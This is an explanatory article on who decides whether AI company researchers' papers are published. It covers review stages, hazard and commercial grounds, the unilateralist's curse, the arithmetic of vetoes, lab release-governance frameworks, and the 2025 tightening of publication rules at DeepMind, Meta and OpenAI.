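# Who decides whether an AI lab's paper is published: final say, escalation and appeal

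## How a paper leaves an AI lab

Publication review is how a company checks its own researchers' papers before anyone outside can read them. AI companies employ scientists who publish much as university scientists do, at conferences, in journals and on preprint servers, which are websites that post papers before other scientists have reviewed them. University scientists usually submit a paper when they think it is ready, but company scientists need permission first. Companies seem to approve most papers, but occasionally one contains something that could help a reader do harm, reveals a trade secret or makes the company look bad. Someone then has to decide whether to publish it in full, cut parts of it, delay it or withhold it.

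### The usual stages

A paper commonly goes to the author's manager, then through a check for patents and trade secrets, then to the lawyers and the communications department, and then, at some labs, through a hazard review, before it goes to a conference or a preprint server. Companies order and name these steps differently.

The manager's approval is mostly a judgement on whether the science is finished and good enough to carry the company's name. People higher up can still overrule it. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) gives the example of a Google paper that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru co-wrote. According to a letter from Google employees, nearly 30 colleagues assessed the paper before it entered PubApprove, the company's approval system, and Gebru's manager and a subject expert approved it in September 2020. In November, managers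 told the authors to retract it or take their names off. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had come in at short notice and ignored relevant research, which the employees disputed in their letter.

The check for patents and trade secrets has to happen before release because publication can do damage that is hard to undo. In Europe, with narrow exceptions, an inventor who publishes before filing for a patent loses the right to one. In the United States, the inventor has one year after publication to file. A trade secret is lost as soon as a paper discloses it.

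For the lawyers and the communications department, the best first-hand description comes from Twitter, which had a machine-learning research team in 2020. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, measured whether the site's ranking software gave some politicians a larger audience than others, a touchy subject for the company, and they explained in a supplement how the paper got out. Four teams had to approve it:

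- Public policy staff considered its likely effect on policy.
- Investor relations staff looked for unreleased information of the kind that securities rules cover.
- Intellectual property lawyers looked for company secrets and checked the licences on outside data.
- Communications staff checked the terminology and planned the publicity, and had no business suggesting changes to how the authors interpreted their findings.

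The authors nominated two technical reviewers, who commented on the science. The review began on 27 August 2020, and a journal editor had the manuscript by 25 September. No reviewer asked for a change.

Google has asked researchers to change the wording or tone of their papers. Dave and Dastin's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (Reuters, 2020) cites a source who said a paper on foreign-language study softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked for it. It also cites internal correspondence in which a senior manager told researchers, shortly before they published a study on recommendation software, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Google had by then added a review for "sensitive topics" to its standard check for things like trade secrets. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails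 about one paper.

Twitter's list has no hazard review, a check for harm that readers could do with the content, but DeepMind, Google's London lab, had one. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes an internal committee that met every two weeks to look at projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, security experts and policy staff. For AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, DeepMind also consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biosecurity and human rights. It concluded that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins. Because this is the company's account of its own most admired project, it is better evidence that the review existed than that it worked well on an ordinary paper.

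### Why the employer can refuse

A paper that employees write as part of their job belongs to the company. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the employer owns the copyright from the start, unless a contract says otherwise.

But copyright protects only the wording, so an author who resigned and wrote up the same finding in new words would probably not infringe it. She would still be bound by the confidentiality agreement she signed when she joined, which forbids her to disclose what the company keeps private. Such agreements are ordinary business practice. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists them alongside patents, copyright and physical security among the ways firms protect what they know.

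Some agreements go much further. In autumn 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain protested against a clause that barred them from criticising the company for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive then told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also dropped the post-employment part for new hires, but not from existing contracts. British law already voids such terms where they would prevent a protected disclosure, which is roughly a public-interest report of a crime, a legal breach or a danger.

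An author usually has no right to publish a paper that the company has refused to approve. The company generally chooses whether to give her reasons, a second reader or an appeal.

### What "hazardous" means

Bostrom, a philosopher, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, a burglar can rob a family more easily if he knows where they keep their money and when they will be home. False information can also do a lot of damage, but the definition doesn't cover it.

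Research is dual-use if people do it for a legitimate purpose but others could use its results for a harmful one. For example, a study of which passwords are easiest to guess helps a website warn its customers, but it also helps a thief guess them. A great deal of science is dual-use in this weak sense, so the label alone cannot be a reason to withhold a paper. That decision should depend on how much harm the results would make possible and how much work a malicious reader would still have to do.

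Bostrom's definition of "information hazard" covers more than most people expect, including embarrassment and the risk that a competitor obtains a firm's intellectual property. A company lawyer worried about a rival and a biologist worried about a weapon can therefore both use the term correctly on a form. Two narrower terms distinguish these concerns. A hazard ground is a reason to withhold a paper because readers could use its content to cause harm, and a commercial ground is a reason to withhold it because of the company's competitive, legal or reputational interest.

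Even a perfect definition of hazard would not settle who applies it. Two labs could use the same definition and still treat the same paper differently, because the head of research has the final say at one and a product executive has it at the other. Whoever has the final say can publish or block a paper, and nobody else inside the lab can overrule them. At Twitter, each of the four teams could veto a paper, while the people who judged the science could only comment. Investor relations could therefore block a sound paper on its own, and in principle a weak paper could be published if all four teams approved it.

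### Peer review and model release

Publication review by an employer differs from peer review, in which outside scientists judge a paper for a conference or journal. Peer reviewers mainly ask whether the work is correct and new. If they reject it, the author can submit it elsewhere or post it online, whereas an employer's refusal applies to every outlet. Conferences sometimes consider harm as well. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 after ethics advisers reviewed them. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, called this a form of "pre-publication review" and used the same phrase for discussions inside research institutions about the ethics of publishing. In an older and stricter sense, the phrase means a government's check of what its current and former employees write.

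Many company papers may never get an outside check. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) found that 4.7% of the industrial studies in its sample were fully published, against 23.2% of academic ones and 14.3% of those by mixed teams. This suggests that company papers often stop at the preprint stage, where the employer's review may be the only serious one, though it does not show that companies blocked the unpublished ones. Screening preprints for dangerous content is still new. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened about 52,000 papers from the biology server bioRxiv for dual-use content and described their analysis as the first systematic one of its kind. Publishers are working on the problem separately from employers. At a September 2025 meeting recorded in WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, journal editors and a preprint publisher compared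 their practices.

A lab decides separately whether to release the model that a paper describes, which would let other people run it. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out that few labs always publish runnable systems, and that papers often lack the models, data and code needed for a straightforward replication. DeepMind released AlphaFold in several parts: two papers in *Nature* with open code, a tool that let anyone enter a protein sequence, and a public database that grew to over 200 million predicted structures. A lab can approve some of these releases and refuse others, which gives it more room for compromise than a choice between publishing and blocking.

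### The earlier norm, and how much anyone knows

For years, approval to publish was close to automatic at industrial labs. Twitter could refuse a paper on various grounds, but Huszár and colleagues knew of no case in which it had. Google Research said publicly that it encouraged publication in scientific venues. In 2021, even after the quarrel over Gebru's paper, a Google research executive told staff that most papers would need no extra vetting, according to Fudzilla's *Google to change AI ethics procedures*.

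Researchers chose employers partly on this understanding. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab. By 2025, DeepMind had tightened its rules and the mood had changed. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces a DeepMind researcher's comment from the *Financial Times*: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. Google was already adjusting the tone of papers in 2020, however, so the change was less sharp than these accounts suggest.

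It is hard to say how often any of this happens, because the companies publish so little about it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names an internal council and its two chairs and says that the council evaluates research against the company's principles. It doesn't give a procedure for papers, a deadline or a route for an author who disagrees. Much of the rest comes from press reports based mostly on unnamed sources. Dave and Dastin relied on eight current and former employees for their account of the "sensitive topics" round, and Google declined to comment. Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* drew on a recording of a staff meeting and an internal email. The *Financial Times* report on DeepMind relied on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns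 Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

Such witnesses saw the process from inside, and internal documents support some of what they told reporters. But an author whose paper passed easily has nothing newsworthy to report, so press accounts probably make review look harsher than it usually is. The first-hand accounts tend to make it look milder, because Huszár and colleagues needed Twitter's approval to publish at all, and the DeepMind account appeared on the company's own website. Apart from Twitter's "never", none of these sources gives a refusal rate.

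### An invented case

Suppose a lab writes 1,000 papers a year. The lab and its numbers are invented, but the scale is plausible, since Techzine reported Dean's count of more than 1,000 research projects at Google in one year. One of the lab's papers presents a model that designs new proteins, which could be useful for medicines and industrial enzymes. Its methods section gives training details that a competitor would want, and one of its results makes one of the company's products look weak. A biosecurity reviewer, who looks for biology that someone could misuse, may want to withhold the paper's appendix.

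Government rules would probably not settle the matter. A July 2026 US policy covers federally funded life-science research (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, 2026), but the invented lab pays for its own work. Even federal funding might not change much. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), reads the policy as leaving purely computational work alone unless it involves an institution or person of concern to the government.

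The paper goes through the company's own review stages, where people who are all doing their jobs want different versions of it. The manager approves it. The patent lawyer wants the training details removed, or at least publication delayed. The communications department would like a gentler sentence about the product. The biosecurity reviewer is unsure about the appendix and suggests giving it only to vetted researchers, which is called managed access. That might not be enough, because Bostrom argues that a general idea can be hazardous without the detailed data, and that a visible attempt to hide something can draw attention to it. The author would give up the appendix if someone explained the danger to her, but she wants to keep everything else, and she suspects that the worry about biology will become an excuse for the other cuts.

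## Choosing who has the final say

The invented lab needs someone to settle the argument over its protein-design paper. It could leave the decision to the authors, or give it to a research lead, the legal and policy staff, a standing council, an executive, the board or an outside body.

### The candidates

Authors know best which results are solid and how much a reader could rebuild from the methods section, and they could decide in an afternoon. Most papers are harmless, so a further check would usually just add delay. But authors also want the paper out, because scientists get hired and promoted on what they publish. Few of them have training in how people misuse research. Nobody can take a paper back once it is online, and in a lab with hundreds of authors, one person's misjudgment could be enough to release something harmful.

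A research lead, who runs a team or the whole research division, can understand the paper in detail without being as invested in it as someone who has spent a year on it. She can compare it with the many others she has seen and can usually decide within days. She needs to recruit scientists who expect to publish, but she also answers to executives who want to keep secrets, so she is probably a fairer judge than most. However, she may know little about biosecurity or patents, and her approval may be overturned, as happened in Timnit Gebru's case at Google.

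Lawyers and policy staff should be able to stop a paper that would break the law, because they know what contracts, patent law and regulators require, which a scientist can easily get wrong. Letting them decide everything else is more doubtful. A lawyer may lose her job for letting a trade secret out but will probably never hear again about a harmless paper she blocked, so when in doubt she will tend to block. Speed is less of a problem, since Twitter's four teams needed only about four weeks.

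A standing council is a fixed group from several departments that meets on a schedule. The DeepMind committee met every two weeks, and Google DeepMind has a review council today. The members together know more than any single manager, and they can remember how they treated the last similar paper, so authors learn what to expect. But each member tends to want what her own department wants, so the council can settle on a compromise that no member would defend alone. An author may struggle to find one member who will explain a refusal.

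An executive can decide in a day once someone has briefed him, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible. He often has authority over both safety and revenue, so he can accept a commercial loss to avoid a danger. But he can't read 1,000 papers a year, so he relies on summaries, which gives a lot of quiet influence to whoever writes them. He also wants the company to do well, so it matters which executive the lab picks. For example, a head of product should not judge a paper that makes the product look weak.

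The board is a sensible last resort for a paper that might contribute to a catastrophe, because directors are less involved with the products than managers are and can overrule the chief executive. It is a bad choice for ordinary papers, because boards usually meet only a few times a year and few directors could follow the science. Directors also have legal duties to the company, so they aren't neutral about its secrets. They are better placed to set the rules and check afterwards how managers applied them.

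An outside body has the least to gain from the company's success, provided it doesn't depend on the company for money, but it is also the worst informed. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" of its safety work. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

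Those assessors study models and don't decide whether papers are published, but an outside panel for papers would probably face the same limits. It would also be slow, because the company would have to brief it on every case. Few companies would let outsiders force them to publish secrets, so an outside body can realistically expect a veto at most.

None of these candidates does well on every count, so a lab will usually involve several of them. It then has to decide how to combine their opinions.

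### When any one of several people can publish

Sometimes several people can each release a paper without the others' consent. For instance, rival labs may have reached the same result, or a co-author at a university may not need the company's permission.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied a general version of this situation, in which several agents can each take a step that would significantly affect the others. Even if every agent cares only about the common good, someone will take the step more often than is optimal if each acts on her own judgement. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

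Ordinary errors in people's estimates are enough to cause the curse, even if no one is selfish or stupid. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that publishing a result would have a value of −1, meaning slightly more harm than good, and that five people estimate this value at −4, −2, −1, 0 and +2. Their average estimate is correct. But the fifth person, the most optimistic, believes that publishing would do good, so she publishes, and the restraint of the other four makes no difference.

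In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

A hazardous paper is more likely to be released when more people can each approve it alone. If each person independently has a 30% chance of wrongly thinking the paper safe, the chance of release is 30% with one decider, 51% with two and 83% with five.

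As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. A researcher who followed it would find out what the others think before posting her paper, and would take their disagreement as a sign that she might be wrong.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes this principle, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede the historical record does not clearly support it, since people who acted without everyone's consent have often done good. The objection seems strong where a company wants to hide an embarrassing result. The principle rests on a model in which everybody cares only about the common good, but four colleagues who would rather not publish may be protecting the company's sales, and then deferring to them corrects no error. The objection is weaker for a paper that could help someone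 cause mass harm, because one optimistic mistake could do serious damage that nobody could undo.

### When any one of several people can block

Vetoes reverse the problem. If everyone must agree before a paper appears, the most pessimistic reviewer decides, and too few papers get out.

An invented example shows how large the effect of letting any reviewer block a paper can be. Suppose five reviewers judge each paper independently, and each wrongly blocks 10% of harmless papers and wrongly clears 30% of hazardous ones. The chance that all five clear a harmless paper is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the lab loses 41% of its harmless papers. The chance that all five clear a hazardous paper is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%.

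| Rule | Harmless papers that never appear | Hazardous papers that get out |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of five can block | 41% | 0.2% |
| Any two of five can block | 8% | 3% |
| Majority of five decides | 0.9% | 16% |
| Any one of five can release | 0.001% | 83% |

The majority figures are the sum of the chances that three, four or five reviewers make the same mistake. Deciding by majority does better than relying on one reviewer on both counts, as does letting any two reviewers block a paper. Neither is as safe as giving each reviewer a veto.

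Whether those vetoes are worthwhile depends on how common hazardous papers are. Compared with a majority vote, they stop about 16 more of every 100 hazardous papers and about 40 more of every 100 harmless ones. If one paper in 100 is hazardous, the lab loses roughly 250 additional harmless papers for each additional hazardous one it stops. If one in ten is hazardous, it loses about 22, and if half are, two or three. A veto therefore makes much more sense for a small group of flagged papers than for everything a lab writes.

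Real reviewers may also behave quite differently from these. At a 10% error rate, Twitter's four teams would have blocked about a third of harmless papers, yet Huszár and colleagues knew of no paper the company had refused. Twitter's reviewers must have been far more reluctant to use their vetoes. That was good for authors, but reviewers who almost never block papers will usually miss more of the bad ones too.

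### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The table also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and inside a company they usually won't be.

Reviewers who share information can miss the same problems. If five reviewers read the same two-page summary, and the author left out the worrying part, all five will miss it. Reviewers who trained in the same field also tend to overlook the same things. If five reviewers always agree, they are no better than one, and the rule for combining their votes makes no difference.

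Even partial agreement among reviewers lets many more hazardous papers through. Suppose the five reviewers vote independently half the time and all vote the same way the other half, with the same individual error rates as before. If any one reviewer can block a paper, the share of hazardous papers that get published rises from 0.2% to 15%. Under a majority vote, it rises from 16% to 23%. The veto is still safer, but it loses most of its apparent advantage. A lab that quotes the 0.2% figure to show how careful it is would be greatly overestimating its safeguards.

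Shared incentives cause a similar problem. Five reviewers who report to the same vice-president will all know if she wants the paper published before a product launch, or not published at all. This makes their votes more alike and less accurate. Adding a sixth reviewer from the same department would do little to fix either problem.

A lab can reduce these effects by choosing reviewers with different managers, giving them the full paper and asking each to write down a verdict before they discuss it. It should still let them discuss it, because one reviewer may know something the others don't. The arithmetic treats all five as equally skilled, but if only one of them understands biosecurity, a simple majority lets four reviewers who are guessing outvote the one who knows the subject.

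### Advice and binding power

By 2023, experts broadly agreed that labs should take precautions of this kind. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues asked experts about 50 practices, including internal review of research before publication, for labs trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A majority of respondents agreed with every practice but one, and average support was 85.2%. The five practices with especially strong support, at 98%, all concerned models, such as testing them for dangerous capabilities before release. The survey is decent evidence that experts favoured publication review, but it is now more than three years old, and support for review doesn't settle who should decide afterwards.

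AI companies say little about who decides whether a paper is published, but they do publish rules about who decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (last revised in July 2026) contain these rules. Both deal with severe risks from AI systems, and neither sets up a procedure for research papers, but they are the most detailed public examples of how these companies divide authority over a dangerous release.

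| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders | Internal experts who draft a risk report, other staff who comment on it and usually some outsiders |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy |
| Who can step in | The board can reverse the decision | The board and a separate trust learn of the decision afterwards, and must approve it first in one special case |

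OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and recommends but cannot block or release anything. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, who settles disagreements within the group. The leadership can decide without the group, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by failing to give its advice.

The group does have some power earlier in the process, because it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The equivalent for papers would be the power to flag a paper, which matters a great deal because an executive can't stop a paper that never reaches him.

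One weakness is that the chief executive's advisers owe their positions to the leadership he heads. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* also notes that OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published the 2025 text. The board offers a more independent check. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had by then left the board's safety committee, which reviews his decisions.

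OpenAI's arrangement may be about to change. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still rating models under the framework in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, refers readers to the older safety framework for details of who decides, and gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary an oversight role for EU purposes.

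OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, says the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the 2025 text, the group reviews every deployment that the framework covers. The difference may only be loose wording, but an author or outsider who relied on the group would want to know which version applies.

At Anthropic, two people decide. If both must approve, either can formally block approval, but the sections on procedure and governance contain no rule for disagreements between them. After they approve a risk report, they send it with the staff feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees choose some of the company's directors.

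The board and the trust must both approve the report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation, treats this requirement as an additional oversight commitment for special cases. In publication review, authors often make a similar argument, that a rival will publish the same thing anyway. They are sometimes right, but the argument is also very convenient for them, so it seems reasonable to ask someone more senior to check it.

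A rule like this depends on who decides whether it applies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so presumably the officer also judges whether their own decision needs further approval. A lab that copied the rule for papers should let somebody else make that judgement.

Anthropic also involves outsiders to some extent. In April 2026, it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). The company asks these reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on whether its cuts to the public version are justified. They can publicly disagree with a cut but can't restore it.

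This kind of publicity can make advice harder to ignore. An executive can easily dismiss a recommendation that nobody else will read, but if colleagues or the public will find out, he will at least need a reason. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and Anthropic shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. For a paper, the lab could show the author what the reviewers recommended.

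Some people would want a safety council to have a binding vote rather than an advisory one. They could argue that an executive under commercial pressure will override his advisers in the cases where their advice matters most. But a council with a binding vote can block papers for years without anyone being clearly responsible for the harm this does. The choice depends largely on whether wrongly publishing something is worse than wrongly blocking it. A binding veto is worth a fair number of wrong refusals if it keeps a seriously hazardous detail from being published, but not if it only stops an awkward sentence about a product.

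### The choice for the protein-design paper

The invented lab gives the final say on the main paper to its head of research, who doesn't run a product. The patent lawyer and the communications department advise in writing, and the author sees their advice. The lawyer can stop the paper only if publishing it would break the law or a contract. The head of research therefore decides how much training detail stays in and whether to soften the sentence about the product.

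The head of research and the biosecurity reviewer must both approve the appendix. If they judge independently and make mistakes at the rates in the table, a hazardous appendix gets out 9% of the time instead of 30%, while a harmless one stays unpublished 19% of the time instead of 10%. This is a reasonable trade, because the lab can release an appendix later but can't withdraw it from people who have already read it, and the rest of the paper can appear in the meantime. The reviewer has to read the appendix itself, since two people who rely on the author's summary would probably make the same mistake.

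The reviewer's veto covers only the appendix, so it can't be used to justify the other cuts, as the author feared it would be. She has less protection against the chief executive, who could still pressure the head of research over the product result. The lab can make this harder by recording who made the decision and why, but a head of research who fears for her job may still give in.

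## How Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI tightened control in 2025

In 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reportedly made it harder for some of their researchers to publish. Outsiders learned about this mainly from employees who spoke to reporters. Those employees described the changes in some detail but said much less about who now had the final say.

### Google DeepMind

On 1 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. According to a summary of the report, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers now needed several approvals to publish a paper. "Strategic" papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) also faced a six-month embargo.

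The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Nolan recounts that it had become harder to publish a technique with commercial value or a result that exposed a weakness in a product. Google had good reason to worry about publishing its techniques. Its researchers had published the transformer, and Márquez points out in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that OpenAI's models depend on it.

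DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini (Google's main family of AI models) or comparisons in which Gemini did badly. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

DeepMind's protection of OpenAI is surprising, since a company that only wanted to beat its rival would gladly publish the rival's flaws. DeepMind reportedly didn't want to look hostile. The scientists' complaints, as these outlets retell them, were about Google's competitive position and image, though a reviewer might also have had a safety reason to delay such a paper, because describing an unfixed flaw can help attackers.

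The outlets all summarised one newspaper article, so they don't independently confirm it. Still, seven witnesses is a fair number, and DeepMind did not deny that its policy had changed. It said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. This is compatible with everything the scientists said, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers a year and still block the few that would embarrass it or help a competitor.

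Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. She may be right, but she was judging the rules as an outsider, and the embargo reportedly applied to strategic work on generative AI, not to all of DeepMind's science.

The best evidence about the motive came nine months later from Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, quotes him as saying that because of commercial pressure "some of those things can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame, but understandable. Hassabis was talking about AI research in general and did not mention the embargo. But he was speaking under his own name and had little to gain from admitting that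 commercial pressure was limiting what scientists could share.

It is less clear how much a company gains from secrecy. People at the top labs commonly tell Albergotti that secrecy hardly affects progress, because researchers change employers so often that the labs might as well publish. If they are right, a six-month embargo protects a technique only until someone who knows it takes a job elsewhere. Hassabis seems to disagree, since he listed the retreat from open research among the things that slow the field down.

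The new rules gave power to the people who grant the additional approvals, but the reports don't identify them. ITdaily attributes the embargoes to DeepMind's management, which could mean almost anyone senior. More approvals also mean more refusals. If each approver wrongly refuses 10% of harmless papers, as in the earlier invented example, a lab that moves from one independent approval to three would wrongly refuse 27% of them instead of 10%.

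Someone also has to decide which papers are strategic. The invented lab's protein-design paper might or might not qualify. Its model generates new proteins, so it is arguably generative AI, and its training details have commercial value. But an author could argue that the work is biology, unrelated to chatbots. If whoever applies the label also runs the product that the paper makes look weak, the author has reason to worry.

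In August 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind and became its chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over its operations. Kavukcuoglu had co-written the company's account of how it reviewed AlphaFold before release. There seems to be no public information on whether he has kept the embargo.

### What the hiring figures can show

Some researchers reportedly left DeepMind because of the new rules. One unnamed source told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish was "a career killer", according to ITdaily. Researchers whose best work stays secret have little to show their next employer.

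In August 2026, figures from Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the market for technical talent, seemed to show the same thing on a larger scale. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan reports these results for DeepMind:

- In 2022–23, it made 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. Zeki recorded no sharper fall for a major AI lab in any region.
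- In the second quarter of 2023, it hired about 12 people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two.
- Of the people who left in the latest 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. That is a reasonable guess, but the figures don't show that the rules caused the decline.

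The timing makes it unclear whether the new rules caused the fall. The high figures come from 2022 and 2023, and the *Financial Times* reported the rules in April 2025, so most of the fall may have happened before DeepMind introduced them. The published figures give only a starting point and an end point, so they can't show whether the decline sped up under the rules.

Any of several other changes over the same period could have produced the same figures, even if the publication rules had stayed the same. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers from competitors, the prospect of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Fortune (2026) also reports delays to the Gemini 3.5 Pro model and a public fight between Google and its staff over defence contracts.

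DeepMind's share could also fall without it hiring fewer people. In an invented example, if it hired 49 of the 100 researchers who took such jobs in one period, then 49 of 263 in a later period because new competitors were hiring too, its share would drop from 49% to 18.6%. Competitors' hiring probably explains part of the actual decline, because OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by roughly 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%, while DeepMind's staff grew by 27%.

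The departures are mixed evidence that publishing limits drove researchers out of DeepMind. More than a third of those who left went to Meta or OpenAI, where other researchers were complaining about limits on publishing. That move makes more sense for someone who wanted more money than for someone who mainly wanted to publish freely. But DeepMind also lost ground in the field that the embargo covered. Specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners, while DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. Strict rules on generative AI papers would produce this pattern, but so would competitors paying the most for people with those skills.

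A better test would compare researchers whose papers DeepMind held back with colleagues who had similar job offers and could publish. Probably only Google has the data for that. Some people very likely left DeepMind because of the rules, since a few have said so, but nobody outside the company can say how many.

### Meta

The evidence about Meta is much thinner. FAIR, the company's fundamental AI research division, had a long-standing reputation for publishing openly. In October 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that FAIR's projects now had to pass a stricter internal review before release. It cited six people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. Some employees said the change limited their scientific freedom.

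Six sources are enough to make the change believable, but the account omits who the reviewers are, what they look for and whether they have blocked a paper. It also includes no response from Meta. A stricter review could mean that a second scientist checks the results, which few researchers would mind, or that a product manager can now veto a paper.

LeCun reportedly considered resigning in September, but this is not strong evidence that the rules were harsh, because he had other reasons to be unhappy. The Information linked his thoughts of resigning partly to Meta's choice of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its new superintelligence labs. LeCun also openly rejected large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as the way forward for AI. He had criticised Donald Trump too, while Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more willing to work with Trump's administration.

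In November 2025, LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company and pursue his own approach to AI. His scientific views had moved so far from Meta's that he might well have left under the old publication rules too, though the dispute over papers may have made the decision easier.

The new review came in while Meta was reorganising its AI work. That timing would fit with the leaders of the superintelligence labs having taken control of FAIR's papers, but The Decoder doesn't report that they did. Nothing seems to have come out since about who runs the review or whether Meta still applies it.

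### OpenAI

At OpenAI, complaints about publishing limits began before 2025. Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised on how to prepare for artificial general intelligence, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. He wrote in a public post that the constraints on publishing had become too much for him. He said OpenAI was so prominent, and people reviewed its work from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*).

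Brundage's post is better evidence than most press reports, because he signed it and was describing his own work. He also wasn't trying to damage the company. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and others commented on drafts of the post, which might have made it milder. Brundage's complaint resembles the problem of many vetoes.

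Brundage had reasons for leaving OpenAI besides its limits on publishing. He thought that people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from the industry, so he expected to be more persuasive outside it. OpenAI was also breaking up his team. Meyer guesses that the loss of its economists may have finally prompted him to leave. In the reply Meyer quotes, an OpenAI spokesperson praised Brundage's plan for independent research but did not address the publishing limits.

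Brundage's economists moved to a team under Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's summary of a WIRED article. Lehane, a former political operative, runs the company's dealings with governments, so the economists had moved from a policy researcher's team to the part of the company that handles its political interests. The reporting line doesn't prove that Lehane approves papers, but an economist who finds that AI destroys jobs would reasonably wonder how Lehane will react.

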